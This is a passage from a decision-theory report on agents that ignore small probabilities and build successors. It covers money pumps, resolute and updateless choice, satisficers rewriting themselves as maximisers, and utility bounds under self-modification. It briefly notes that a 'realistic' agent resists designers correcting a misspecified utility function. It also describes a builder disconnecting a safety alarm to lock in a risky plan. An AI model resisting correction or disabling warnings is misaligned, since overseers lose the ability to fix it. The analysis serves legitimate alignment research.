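The less likely the news was, the more the builder must raise the successor's threshold. Suppose the successor decides only after an event that had probability s, and nothing as good as the prize can happen otherwise. A prize with probability w after the event had probability s × w before it. The builder ignores the prize if s × w is at most ε, or equivalently if w is at most ε/s. A successor that updates on the event would therefore need a threshold of ε/s to agree with its builder about every prize of this kind. In W4, this is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. (Armstrong's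 figure of 1.5% is enough for the one coupon in his example.) With the same ε, the successor would need a threshold of 10% after an event that had a 10% chance. After an event that had a chance below 1%, it would need a threshold above 100%, so it would have to ignore even a certain prize.

No single number can do this for a successor that will learn many things. Making the threshold less abrupt doesn't help either. Kosonen discusses a version of discounting that shrinks probabilities just above the threshold without reducing them to zero. In W4, a successor with this rule would give the 1.5% chance less weight than before but still some, while its builder gave the 0.75% chance none.

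The disagreement violates independence, as does the agent's change of mind in the lottery. Mixing both options with the same chance of no offer lowers the probability of every prize, so a high enough chance of no offer will push any prize's probability below the threshold. This doesn't affect an expected utility maximiser, because halving the chance of an offer halves the difference in value between buying and refusing but doesn't change its sign. Kosonen shows that naive, state and tail discounting all violate independence in this way.

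In another post from March 2015, *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong says that violating independence puts an agent under pressure to modify itself or its successors, because it can lose resources for no gain. The pressure grows the more often the agent meets situations where this happens, so an agent that makes trillions of related decisions is under a great deal of it, while one that makes a single decision is under none. Armstrong thinks an agent under such pressure would tend towards behaving like an expected utility maximiser, though perhaps not for its original utility function. He therefore proposes asking what stable design an unstable agent would turn into, and whether that design would still resist Pascal's mugger.

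### Paying to bind a successor

A money pump illustrates the loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Kosonen applies his money pump for the independence axiom to discounting small probabilities. In both versions, a single agent makes two choices, but in the version below, a builder makes the first and its successor makes the second. The numbers are chosen for this report.

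The builder owns a mining claim and has a threshold t of 1%. A survey has a 1.2% chance of finding ore, and the claim is worth nothing if it finds none. If the survey finds ore, the successor can either sell the claim for 10 or dig, which has a 50% chance of yielding 1,000 and otherwise yields nothing. Before the survey, a lawyer offers to draw up a contract requiring the successor to sell. The fee is 0.01, payable whatever the survey finds.

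| Plan | Possible gain | Value with clipping | Value with tail discounting | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, and sell any ore | 1.2% chance of 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Contract to sell any ore | The same, less the fee of 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| No contract, and dig for any ore | 0.6% chance of 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The builder predicts the second choice before making the first, which decision theorists call backward induction. If the survey finds ore, a successor with the builder's rule will compare a sure 10 with a 50% chance of 1,000, and it will dig. Before the survey, the chance of getting 1,000 this way is only 0.6%, which the builder ignores. It therefore assigns no value to leaving the successor free and some value to the contract, so it pays the lawyer. A successor willing to sell would have given the builder the same result without the fee.

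With clipping, the builder would pay a fee of up to 0.12. With tail discounting, it would pay only up to about 0.02, because the rule removes the top 1% of outcomes, which includes most of the 1.2% chance. An expected utility maximiser would pay nothing, because it would want the successor to dig, which is worth fifty times as much in expectation as selling.

Gustafsson requires that the victim of a money pump know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. The builder meets this condition. One might object that selling for free was never available to the builder, given what its successor would do. Gustafsson replies that the argument is against the agent's preferences, because they make the free plan unavailable, and not against the first choice, which is reasonable given those preferences. Kosonen gives the same answer.

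The reply matters in practice when the second chooser is a machine. A person can't easily change their own preferences, but the builder is designing its successor's, so it doesn't need a lawyer if it can make a successor that sells. The money pump is therefore a reason for a discounting builder not to copy itself. Instructing the successor directly to sell would do less damage than changing its threshold, though. To make the successor sell by changing the threshold, the builder would have to raise it to at least 50%, and the successor would then ignore most of the risks it met in its other work. (Tail discounting with a threshold of 50% would leave no outcomes to consider.)

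### Ways to avoid paying

Kosonen considers several policies that might let a discounting agent keep its rule and avoid the money pump. One is myopic choice, in which the agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. An agent that chooses this way can lose money, as in the example that opens Gustafsson's book. A professor prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, pays a dean $20 for each of three exchanges, and ends up with the original contract.

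A myopic builder refuses the lawyer's contract because it could sell the claim without one, so the fee would buy nothing. But it loses if the case is reversed. Suppose an existing contract obliges the successor to dig, and the lawyer offers, for a fee of 0.01, to replace it with a right to sell the claim for 10. The myopic builder values digging at nothing and selling at 0.12, so it pays. If the survey then finds ore, the lawyer offers to exchange the right to sell for the right to dig, and the successor accepts. The builder and successor are then back to their original arrangement, but have lost the fee.

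Foresight would have prevented this loss, but it also led the builder to pay in the original case. Foresight does not always protect agents from exploitation either. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz constructs a money pump for circular preferences that works even on agents who use backward induction, provided the exploiter is persistent.

Another of Kosonen's cases against myopic choice, Discounter's Ruin, can be pictured as a line of successors that make one decision each and have a threshold just below 1%. The first can take a 1% chance of $10, at the risk of losing a cent. If it wins, the second can give up the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, at the risk of losing $10. If that wins too, the third can give up the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million, at the risk of losing $10,000. Each accepts, since a 1% chance is large enough to count and the prize is a thousand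 times bigger than the last. Together they have taken a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of success, which the first would have ignored if offered the whole gamble at once. A longer line could gamble on a prize with any chance of success, however small, without any member breaking the rule.

Resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to its earlier plan as long as nothing unexpected has happened, avoids all of these losses. If the successor keeps to the builder's plan in this way, it sells the claim for 10 and nobody pays a fee. The successor turns down a gamble it would otherwise value at 500, but Kosonen thinks a discounter could accept this.

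Her objection comes from a version with losses instead of gains. As an illustration, suppose the successor will run a chemical plant for a day, and there is a 2% chance that an alarm will sound. If there is no alarm, the plant earns 1. After an alarm, the successor can shut the plant down and earn nothing, or carry on. If it carries on, there is a 51% chance that the plant earns 1 and a 49% chance of an explosion with utility −1,000,000.

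A builder with a threshold of 1% compares the two plans in advance. If the successor will shut down after an alarm, the plant has a 98% chance of earning 1, so the plan is worth 0.98. If the successor will carry on, the overall chance of an explosion is 2% × 49%, or 0.98%. The builder ignores the explosion, however bad it would be, and values the plan at 1. It therefore wants the successor to carry on. A resolute successor would do so even after hearing the alarm, accepting a 49% chance of disaster to gain a single unit. Kosonen writes that "no reasonable theory recommends making this choice". The builder would still want the successor to carry on if the alarm had a 1.01% chance of sounding and meant a 99% chance of an explosion, because the overall chance of an explosion would still be just under 1%.

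The problem remains without resolute choice, because the builder would still lock in the decision beforehand if it could, and builders often can. The easiest way to do so here is to disconnect the alarm. An exact copy of the builder that never heard an alarm would run the plant all day, as the builder wants. A builder that clips would give up as much as 0.02 to have the alarm disconnected. Decision theorists have long known that agents who violate independence sometimes avoid free information, such as the alarm's warning in this case.

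A defender of discounting could reply, as Kosonen mentions, that calling the locked-in choice irrational may simply assume that the builder's original preference was irrational, which is the point in dispute. They could also reply that the example depends on an unrealistically high threshold. With Monton's threshold of about one in a quadrillion, the builder would make this mistake only if the alarm had roughly a two-in-a-quadrillion chance of sounding. That makes the problem much rarer, provided the builder's estimates of such tiny chances are reasonably accurate.

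Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. Read as designs for a successor, they differ in how they would get it to sell the claim:

- It might sell while preferring to dig. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about.
- It might come to prefer selling once it has the plan. But if agents have to change their preferences to escape exploitation, he argues, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".
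- It might be unable to depart from the plan. Gustafsson objects that making a plan doesn't normally take away the ability to break it.
- It might care about keeping to plans for its own sake, either as part of its ordinary preferences or as a separate preference about which preferences to act on. He sees no reason to care, at the moment of choice, about the bare fact that someone once made a plan.
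- It might keep to the plan only when it has no preference for departing from it. This doesn't help here, because the successor strictly prefers to dig.

Most of these objections concern whether the successor would be rational, and a builder that wants the claim sold may not mind if its successor's motives are odd. But Gustafsson also objects that changing an agent's preferences or removing its options is an extra step that can cost something, and this objection still applies. If binding the successor costs more than 0.12, a clipping builder will leave it unbound and face the original problem.

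*Closest stable alternative preferences* describes Armstrong's "unlosing" agent, which closely resembles the resolute one. It follows its own preferences but records its past decisions, and it chooses differently whenever its preferences would lead to a money-pump loss. A successor built like this would need its builder's record as well as its own. Armstrong doubts that real agents could store their whole history and consult it for every decision.

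The last policy is self-regulation, which Kosonen adapts from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent following this policy avoids, if possible, any option that may lead it to follow a plan it would reject in a direct choice among all the plans. Of the three plans for the mining claim, the builder would choose to have its successor sell without a contract. But if the builder refuses the contract, the successor digs, and if the builder signs, it pays the fee. Both options lead to a plan the builder would have rejected, so self-regulation gives it no guidance.

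Kosonen also tries a narrower rule, under which an agent must not pay for a plan that it could keep for free. The builder then refuses the contract and is left with a successor that digs, which the builder values at nothing. The rule can also let the builder overpay. Suppose the builder starts with a successor that must dig, and can pay either 0.01 for a right to sell or 0.02 for a binding sale. It foresees that a successor with a right to sell would dig anyway, so it pays 0.02. The rule allows this because the builder didn't start with the sale, even though the successor could have made the same sale using the 0.01 right.

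Extending the rule to forbid overpaying makes the builder keep the successor that digs, which it likes less than the overpriced sale. The extended rule also fails if the lawyer offers a contract with a 1.19% chance of the sale instead of 1.2%. That contract is not the same plan at a higher price, so the rule doesn't forbid the builder to buy it.

### Using the builder's original probabilities

The remaining option is to bind the successor to the builder's original probabilities, as in updateless decision theory, and keep the same threshold. This works in all the cases where an updating copy acted against its builder's wishes. In W4, the bound successor still gives the coupon a 0.75% chance and refuses it. It sells the mining claim without a contract, and a line of such successors would not take part in Discounter's Ruin. The builder doesn't need to calculate a new threshold of ε/s for each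 piece of news, because the original probabilities already include s. Nobody can make money by exploiting disagreements between the builder and its successor.

The drawback is that the successor acts on odds it knows are out of date, so it sells the claim instead of digging and runs the plant through the alarm. The disaster requires both the threshold and the old probabilities. An updateless agent that maximised expected utility would dig and shut the plant down, because it acts on news in the ordinary way when no predictor is involved. An agent that discounted but updated would also shut the plant down, since a 49% chance is far above its threshold.

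Binding can even remove the protection that discounting was supposed to provide. In a further example made for this report, the builder thinks there is a 0.5% chance that an epidemic will strike the town its successor manages, and that every outcome of an epidemic is worse than any ordinary year. With a threshold of 1%, all the epidemic outcomes lie below the lower cut point, so the builder counts each of them as equal to the worst ordinary year. The epidemic then comes, and Pascal's mugger asks for the town's medical supplies in exchange for an astronomical reward.

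- *If the successor refuses*, the town is in an epidemic. By the builder's original calculation, this counts as the worst ordinary year.
- *If it hands over the supplies*, the town is almost certainly in a much worse epidemic. This also counts as the worst ordinary year. But there is a minute chance of the reward, which counts as the best ordinary year.

The bound successor therefore gives the mugger the supplies. An exact copy of the builder that updated on the epidemic would refuse, because it would count their loss in full and ignore the tiny chance of the reward.

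A builder that foresaw this could let its successor start afresh, with new probabilities and a new ultra-choice, whenever something happens that had a chance below 1%. But any exact set of instrument readings is less likely than that, so the successor would start afresh every minute and become an updating agent again. To avoid this, the builder would have to group events into broader kinds, such as "an epidemic" or "an ordinary day", and then decide which kinds were improbable enough to let the successor abandon its plan. Naive discounting has the same problem in deciding what counts as one outcome, and in both cases the threshold doesn't determine how to group events.

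## Why it might build successors that count small probabilities

A builder might leave the threshold out of its successor altogether, instead of raising or lowering it. Armstrong had already argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that another kind of restrained agent would do much the same. These agents, called satisficers, stop looking for improvements once they have found something good enough.

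### The satisficer argument

Armstrong's satisficer wants its expected utility to reach a certain level. If it values paperclips and its target is nine, it will be content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser would carry on, perhaps turning the whole universe into paperclips, so the satisficer looks safer. But a satisficer that can rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximiser. Armstrong's reason is that for any utility function U,

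E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes picks a lower one. The maximiser should therefore do at least as well in expectation, though this can fail if other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its target, a maximiser could carry out that strategy or find a better one. If rewriting itself as a maximiser is simpler than the strategy, the satisficer may as well do that.

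Some readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to change if its present plan already meets the target. Another reader gave a case where it does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so she expects (½ × 8) + (½ × 9) = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and expect (½ × 8) + (½ × 10) = 9, which meets it. Sally therefore turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

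But Sally gains by planning ahead, which she could have done without becoming a maximiser. As a further comment noted, a satisficer that used updateless decision theory would choose a whole strategy at the start, and could choose one that includes turning down the nine.

The objection most relevant to discounting was that a cautious agent might not want to become a maximiser, because a maximiser buys any lottery ticket whose expected value exceeds its price, and a cautious agent might not. Armstrong replied that this caution makes the satisficer worse at maximising expected utility. That is a good answer for his satisficer, which aims for a level of expected utility, but it doesn't work for an agent that measures success in some other way.

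Another comment shows that a satisficer's choice depends on how it counts paperclips. A 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips gives ten paperclips in expectation, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer. A satisficer that caps each outcome at nine paperclips before calculating the expected number would value the gamble at 9 × 10^-100, and would much rather make nine paperclips for certain. A maximiser would take the gamble, so it would be a poor replacement for this satisficer.

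A discounter is like the second satisficer. If we replace expected utility with clipped expectation in Armstrong's inequality, the same reasoning implies that the best successor maximises clipped expectation. In the earlier fund example, a successor that maximised expected utility would pay the mugger, and the builder would count the payment as a pure loss. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that in some situations maximisers will "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door", and a builder that agreed would not want to create one.

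The part of Armstrong's argument about ease does carry over. In an example made for this report, a successor will earn 10, but there is a 0.5% chance that a swindler will approach it with a wild promise. A successor without a threshold would hand over everything and end up with −1,000. A clipping builder with ε at 0.01 counts the −1,000 as 10, because it lies below the lower cut point. The builder therefore ignores the danger that the threshold guards against and values both designs at 10, so it leaves the threshold out if adding it takes any effort or resources.

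This argument works only if the successor is unlikely to meet a long shot. A commenter under *Anti-Pascaline agent* pointed out that a maximiser with unbounded utility has much better ways to pursue enormous utility than paying a mugger. It would look for the most promising long shot and put its resources there. The builder would then be almost certain that those resources would be lost, and would readily go to the trouble of adding a threshold. The danger is therefore mostly with narrow successors that can't search for long shots.

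If the threshold did disappear, later generations would probably not restore it. A maximiser might still correct its successor's estimates of small probabilities, but in the model in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), the correction scales up the very lowest estimates.

### Halving the threshold and selling small chances

One of two other proposals from the discussion of Armstrong's agent for avoiding the threshold is for the agent to replace itself with a version that has half the threshold. If that were always worthwhile, each new version would do the same. Starting from Buffon's value, the threshold would fall below Monton's in fewer than 40 generations.

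The short reply, that the successor would take risks its builder would refuse, is enough to stop the series at the first step. Suppose ε is 1% and a ticket that costs 1 has a 0.75% chance of paying 1,000. A successor with a threshold of 0.5% values the ticket at 6.5 after its cost and buys it. The builder ignores the prize, so it values the purchase at −1. If no gain or loss has a probability between 0.5% and 1%, the two agents behave alike, and the builder gains nothing by halving the threshold. Halving can benefit the builder only when the successor makes its choices one at a time, as in world W3.

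In the other proposal, the agent creates an "insurance company", a subagent (an agent that works for it) with a small stock of utility to spend. When any later subagent comes across a reward whose probability is below ε, the company buys the reward from it for roughly its expected value. The subagent gets a guaranteed amount of utility instead of a tiny chance at the reward, so it no longer ignores the reward. According to the proposal, the agent has in effect set ε to zero.

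Whether the builder would want such a company depends on what the company ends up holding. Suppose ε is 1%, and each of 1,000 subagents can spend 0.5 on a ticket with a 0.1% chance of paying 1,000. The company offers 1 for each ticket, so every subagent buys one and sells it to the company. The company and the subagents all belong to the builder, so the payments between them cancel out, and the builder is left with 1,000 tickets at a total cost of 500.

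- *If each ticket has its own draw*, there is a 63% chance that at least one wins. The upper cut point is at four wins, and the builder values the whole scheme at about 496.
- *If all the tickets depend on the same draw*, there is a 0.1% chance of winning a million and otherwise nothing. The builder ignores the prize and values the scheme at −500.

The expected utility is 500 in both cases. The builder creates the company only in the first, so the scheme doesn't remove the builder's threshold. But it gives the builder a reason to want at least one subagent that counts 0.1% chances, because a company that applied a 1% threshold to each ticket separately would buy none of them.

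### Risks that add up

The company looks at many small chances together. A builder does the same when it designs a successor, because the design determines how the successor will act in every situation it meets. So choosing a successor amounts to choosing a policy, and an agent can reasonably accept a policy made up of choices that it would refuse one at a time.

A casino game without tiny probabilities illustrates the point. Pressing a button wins $1 with probability 60% and loses $1 with probability 40%. A cautious agent with $100 might decline to press it, since the average gain is only 20 cents. But the same agent might well switch on a machine that presses the button 100 times. The average gain would then be $20, with a standard deviation of about $9.80, and the chance of losing money overall would be only about 2%.

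Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people think about the long series to which each moral decision belongs, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. A builder choosing a rule for its successor's whole working life is thinking about such a series.

But a long series only helps if it is long enough for some of the gambles to succeed, which takes roughly 1/p attempts if each has probability p of success. Kosonen gives an example in which even a very long series is too short. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin. Heads will create an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails will bring fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. There is time for 20 million tosses before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, but the coin is so biased that the chance of getting even one head in all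 of them is 1 in 10^(10^100). A maximiser accepts every toss and almost certainly brings about a billion years of torture, while a discounter that considers all 20 million tosses together still refuses.

For risks that do add up, we can work out what threshold the successor needs. Suppose it will face n independent risks, each with probability p. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

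which is about np when np is small. A builder that applies threshold t to the whole policy pays attention once this chance exceeds t. A successor that judges each risk separately will therefore agree with its builder only if its own threshold is about t/n.

The self-driving car discussed earlier overtakes 10,000 times. If its builder wants to ignore only crash risks below 1 in 10,000 over the car's whole life, it must set the car's threshold at about 1 in 100 million for each manoeuvre. For a successor that will take a trillion such risks, the threshold would be 10^-16, lower than Monton's. If each generation of successors takes ten times as many risks as the last, the threshold has to fall by a factor of ten each time. If the line never ends, any fixed risk that keeps recurring will almost certainly happen eventually, so no threshold above zero is low enough. The successors would then count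 every probability, even though the builder kept its own threshold t.

The previous section described an opposite effect, in which a successor that acts only after an unlikely event needs a higher threshold. When both effects apply, the threshold is roughly t/(sn), where s is the probability of the event. For example, if a rescue robot has a one in 100 chance of being needed and would then take 100 independent risks, the effects cancel out and it can use the builder's threshold.

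### Many decisions that depend on one fact

A car that ignores only probabilities below one in 100 million will overtake safely, but it will also listen to a swindler who has a one-in-a-million chance of being honest, even though its builder would ignore him. If the car applies this lower threshold to every decision, it loses the protection that the builder gets from a higher one.

Meeting the swindler again and again doesn't change the builder's mind. Suppose that a far-fetched hypothesis has probability q, and that a successor will make n decisions that can pay off only if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, each decision pays off with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that at least one pays off is

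q × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

which can never exceed q, however large n is. If q is no greater than t, a builder that evaluates whole policies ignores the hypothesis for good. Kosonen makes the same point about a googolplex of agents who all face Pascal's mugger. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so the chance that any of them gets the reward is still tiny even if they all pay.

The table compares a builder with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 to a successor with a threshold of t/n. The successor makes 10,000 decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The calculations are this report's own.

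| What the decisions depend on | Chance that at least one pays off | Builder | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unrelated facts | About 1 in 100 | Counts it | Counts it |
| 1,000 unrelated facts, ten decisions each | About 1 in 1,000 | Counts it | Counts it |
| 50 unrelated facts, 200 decisions each | About 1 in 20,000 | Ignores it | Counts it |
| One fact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ignores it | Counts it |

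The successor can't tell these cases apart, because each one presents the same one-in-a-million chance. To act as the builder wants, it would have to know which of its past and future decisions depend on the same facts.

The second row is also awkward for the builder. A thousand muggers with unrelated stories can get its money, but one mugger telling the same story a thousand times can't. With Monton's threshold, it would take fewer than ten unrelated muggers of the kind in Bostrom's dialogue, each with a 10^-16 chance of being honest. A builder that evaluates whole policies would have a motive to create a successor that collects unrelated long shots until their combined probability passed the threshold. Such a successor would be nearly as easy to exploit as a maximiser.

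The defence is that far-fetched stories are rarely independent of each other. If every mugger claims to use magic, they are all lying unless magic exists. If the chance that magic exists is below the threshold, so is the chance that any of them is telling the truth, however many there are. The builder's protection therefore depends on how its beliefs about these stories are connected, and a successor could get those connections wrong even if it inherited the right threshold.

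### Which choices belong together

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about individual people who ignore small probabilities. In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs objected that such people will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. Smith and Monton, according to Kosonen, reply that a person must judge relevantly similar choices together. If an outcome's total probability across those choices is above the threshold, the person shouldn't ignore that outcome in any of them. This reply assumes that rational people can commit themselves to future choices.

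A forum essay, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, applies this to seatbelts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, so driving one mile carries about two in a billion. A driver who ignored risks below one in 100 million and decided separately for each mile would never wear a seatbelt on the journey, even if they thought a 500-mile journey called for one. The essay recommends choosing a policy based on the total risk, which is about one in 100 over a lifetime of driving.

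Monton doesn't explain how to judge choices together, and the essay tries to fill the gap. Its first attempt is to merge improbable outcomes until their combined probability reaches the threshold and then use their average value. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and an agent can exchange one unit of utility for either of these gambles:

- Gamble A has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ten million units and the same chance of one unit.
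- Gamble B has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ten million units and the same chance of nine million.

In both gambles, the chance of winning something is above the threshold, although neither prize is probable enough alone. After averaging, A is worth about 6.7 units, so the agent accepts it. But the agent meant to ignore A's only large prize, which counts only because its probability was combined with that of the tiny prize. The essay therefore merges only outcomes of similar size, which makes A worthless but not B. It notes that this fails for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two prizes are similar enough to merge, so the agent ignores them all.

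Armstrong's clipping gives the intended answers without a rule about similar sizes. It counts A's large prize as one unit, so A is worth almost nothing. It counts B's larger prize as nine million units, so B is worth 12 units. In the gamble with two million prizes, it lowers the two largest prizes to the value of the third largest and counts the rest in full, so the agent would give up almost anything to play.

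However, clipping doesn't settle which decisions to put into one calculation. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that discounting always depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A builder can't easily avoid this problem by letting the successor adjust its threshold to the situation, for example by recalculating t/n for each group of similar choices. Cibinel argues that a threshold that varies with context still leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences.

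The dispute becomes harder when different agents make the choices. In Kosonen's Asteroid case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.5% chance, and the threshold for ignoring a chance is 1%. An operator who considers only one system ignores its chance and doesn't fire, to save the cost. If every operator does this, the asteroid hits, but if they all fire, they have a 99.3% chance of stopping it.

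Kosonen concludes that discounters need a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making, under which agents must consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Discounters might follow it by lowering their thresholds until such cases no longer arise, or by treating everyone's choices as if one agent faced them in sequence. A reader of the online *Summary* of her argument objects that someone who cares only about outcomes should compare the options available to them. An operator can't choose what the other 999 will do, so the group's chance of success seems irrelevant to that operator's decision. A commenter on the seatbelt essay makes a similar distinction. The commenter thinks people should adopt policies for their own driving, because an excuse for not wearing a seatbelt today will work just as well tomorrow, but says that one person has much less influence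 over what humanity does.

Unlike a single operator, a builder that designs all 1,000 operators can choose to have all of them fire, and it can compare that option with the others in the ordinary way. It also has more control over its successors than a driver has over next year's habits. The objection to collective evaluation is therefore weak when the builder makes its design, and the builder has good reason to want successors that count a 0.5% chance in this case.

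The objection applies again once the successors are at work and each faces its own decision. A successor with an exact copy of the builder's threshold will not fire if it considers only the effects of its own act. One justification Kosonen considers, based on evidential decision theory, might help. The theory tells an agent to prefer the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If the operators are identical and in identical situations, one operator's decision to fire is strong evidence that the others will fire too, so each can treat the group's 99.3% chance as relevant. Kosonen notes that this works less well the more the agents differ, and a builder's successors might differ considerably after years in different jobs.

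Collective evaluation also makes the right choice for one agent depend on others it may never meet. A builder with a 1% threshold would want the operator of a single defence system to save the cost of firing, but would want the same operator to fire if there were 1,000 systems, even if they were too far apart to affect one another. Kosonen points out that the principle requires knowing who counts as an agent, and asks whether small children, animals, aliens and AI do. A builder is also uncertain about the successors that its own successors will build. If it underestimates how many there will be, it will set their thresholds too high, and they will ignore risks that together exceed t. If it overestimates the number, they will accept long shots that it would have refused.

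## Whether a limit on utility would be inherited more reliably

A limit on utility is an alternative to a probability threshold that changes what an agent values rather than how it treats probabilities. If no outcome is worth more than M units, a chance p of any outcome can add at most p × M to an option's expected utility. With a limit of a million, a one-in-a-billion chance of paradise is worth at most a thousandth of a unit, and a mugger can't raise that figure by promising more. A limit on how negative utility can be restricts the effect of threats in the same way.

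An agent with limited utility still counts every probability and maximises expected utility, so it satisfies independence and does not come to disagree with its builder when it learns something new. In the chemical plant example, a builder with a threshold wanted its successor to carry on after the alarm. A builder with limited utility wants the successor to shut the plant down, and an exact copy that has heard the alarm agrees, as long as the lower limit is more than about one unit below zero.

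The standard theory already requires such a limit. Kosonen explains that if utility had no upper limit, a gamble like the St Petersburg game could have infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing it, however small, would also have infinite expected utility and so would be better than any ordinary good. That would violate continuity, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

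Without a limit on utility, even an agent that counts every probability can disagree with its successor. Kosonen describes a money pump that works when a builder makes the first choice and its successor makes the second. The builder holds a ticket for a slightly improved St Petersburg game, which creates 2^n + 1 happy lives, where n is the number of coin tosses. Once the result is known, the successor may pay $100 to swap the ticket for one to a new game that creates 2^n. Any result is finite and the new ticket has infinite expected value, so the successor always swaps. The builder would rather keep the better ticket and the $100, so it pays $50 in advance to prevent the swap. If both had the same limited utility function, the successor would swap only after a poor result, and the builder would want it to.

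The forum essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* cites a related proof by the philosopher Vann McGee. In the proof, a casino offers an agent with unlimited utility an endless series of bets. Each bet looks favourable, but an agent that accepts them all is sure to lose. The author concedes that nobody has time for infinitely many bets. A commenter says the problem disappears if the agent thinks large prizes are so improbable that its expected utility is always finite. The author replies that this would require very strange beliefs.

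### When agents keep their utility functions

A limit is part of an agent's utility function, and there are proofs that some agents will not change theirs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considers an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action and the program that will make its next choice. It values a program by adding the utility of the present situation to the expected value of what follows:

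value now = u(now) + γ × Σ p(o) × value after o

Here o is a possible next observation, p(o) is its probability, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less.

Hibbard shows that this agent never replaces its program. A program's value is an average over the observations that could follow, so another program could be strictly better only if it did better after at least one of them. None can, because the original program already makes the best available choice after every observation. The proof assumes that γ is constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

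Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that the result depends on how the agent judges its own future. They distinguish three kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either its present policy or the modified one | Gives itself a utility function that is always satisfied |
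| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy, even if it modifies itself | Is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The modified policy | Makes only harmless changes |

In their example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it reset its utility function to give the highest score to every position. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and no longer cares about chess. A realistic agent foresees that it would then play badly, which is a loss under its present utility function, so it leaves the function alone. A hedonistic agent would also abandon a limit on utility if it could choose a function with a higher ceiling.

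Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by its original utility function. They don't need to assume, as Hibbard does, that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but not in a way that makes it act worse.

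In both papers, the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.99, an agent's total utility cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. These agents' utility is therefore already limited, and the realistic agents have no motive to build successors that pursue outcomes worth more than the limit.

In the earlier swindler example, a clipping builder ignored the 0.5% chance that its successor would end up with −1,000 instead of 10, so it would not go to any trouble to install a threshold. A builder with utility limits of −1,000 and 1,000 would count that chance and value an unprotected successor at about (0.995 × 10) − (0.005 × 1,000), or 4.95. It would therefore give up as much as 5.05 to install the same limits in its successor.

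The same stability would preserve a mistake in the limit. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a wrongly specified utility function, so designers who set the limit too low may be unable to raise it. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do.

### Where a threshold breaks the proofs

An agent that applies a threshold to whole policies also has no strict preference for modifying itself, by the extension of the first tiling theorem. But the arguments of Hibbard and of Everitt and colleagues do not apply to such an agent, because both rely on value being an average that counts every observation.

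In his proof, Hibbard infers that a program that is better than another overall must also be better after at least one observation. With clipping, this inference fails in Armstrong's world W4, where the successor has only a 50% chance of being offered a coupon. The builder prefers a policy of refusing the coupon to one of buying it, but refusing is not better after either observation. If the offer comes, buying is better by the same rule, and if it doesn't, the two policies do equally well.

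Everitt and colleagues assume that every possible observation has a probability above zero. A successor that would act badly after even one of them then has a strictly lower value, so a realistic agent won't choose it. A clipping builder might choose it. If the observation has a 0.5% chance and the bad results all fall below the lower cut point, the mistake doesn't lower the value the builder assigns to the successor, so the builder is indifferent between that successor and one without the fault.

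### Whether refusing long shots is the same as limiting utility

Some of Armstrong's readers thought he had only described limited utility in a roundabout way. One objector in the discussion of *Anti-Pascaline agent* thought the designer should simply lower the utility of the outcomes in question. The objector argued that the only other reason to adjust the agent's choices would be distrust of its probabilities.

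Another reader based the point on von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, under which an agent's utilities are numbers that describe which gambles it accepts. The reader would not pay $100 for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of any reward. (A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 10^100.) On this definition, someone who refuses every such gamble cannot have unlimited utility.

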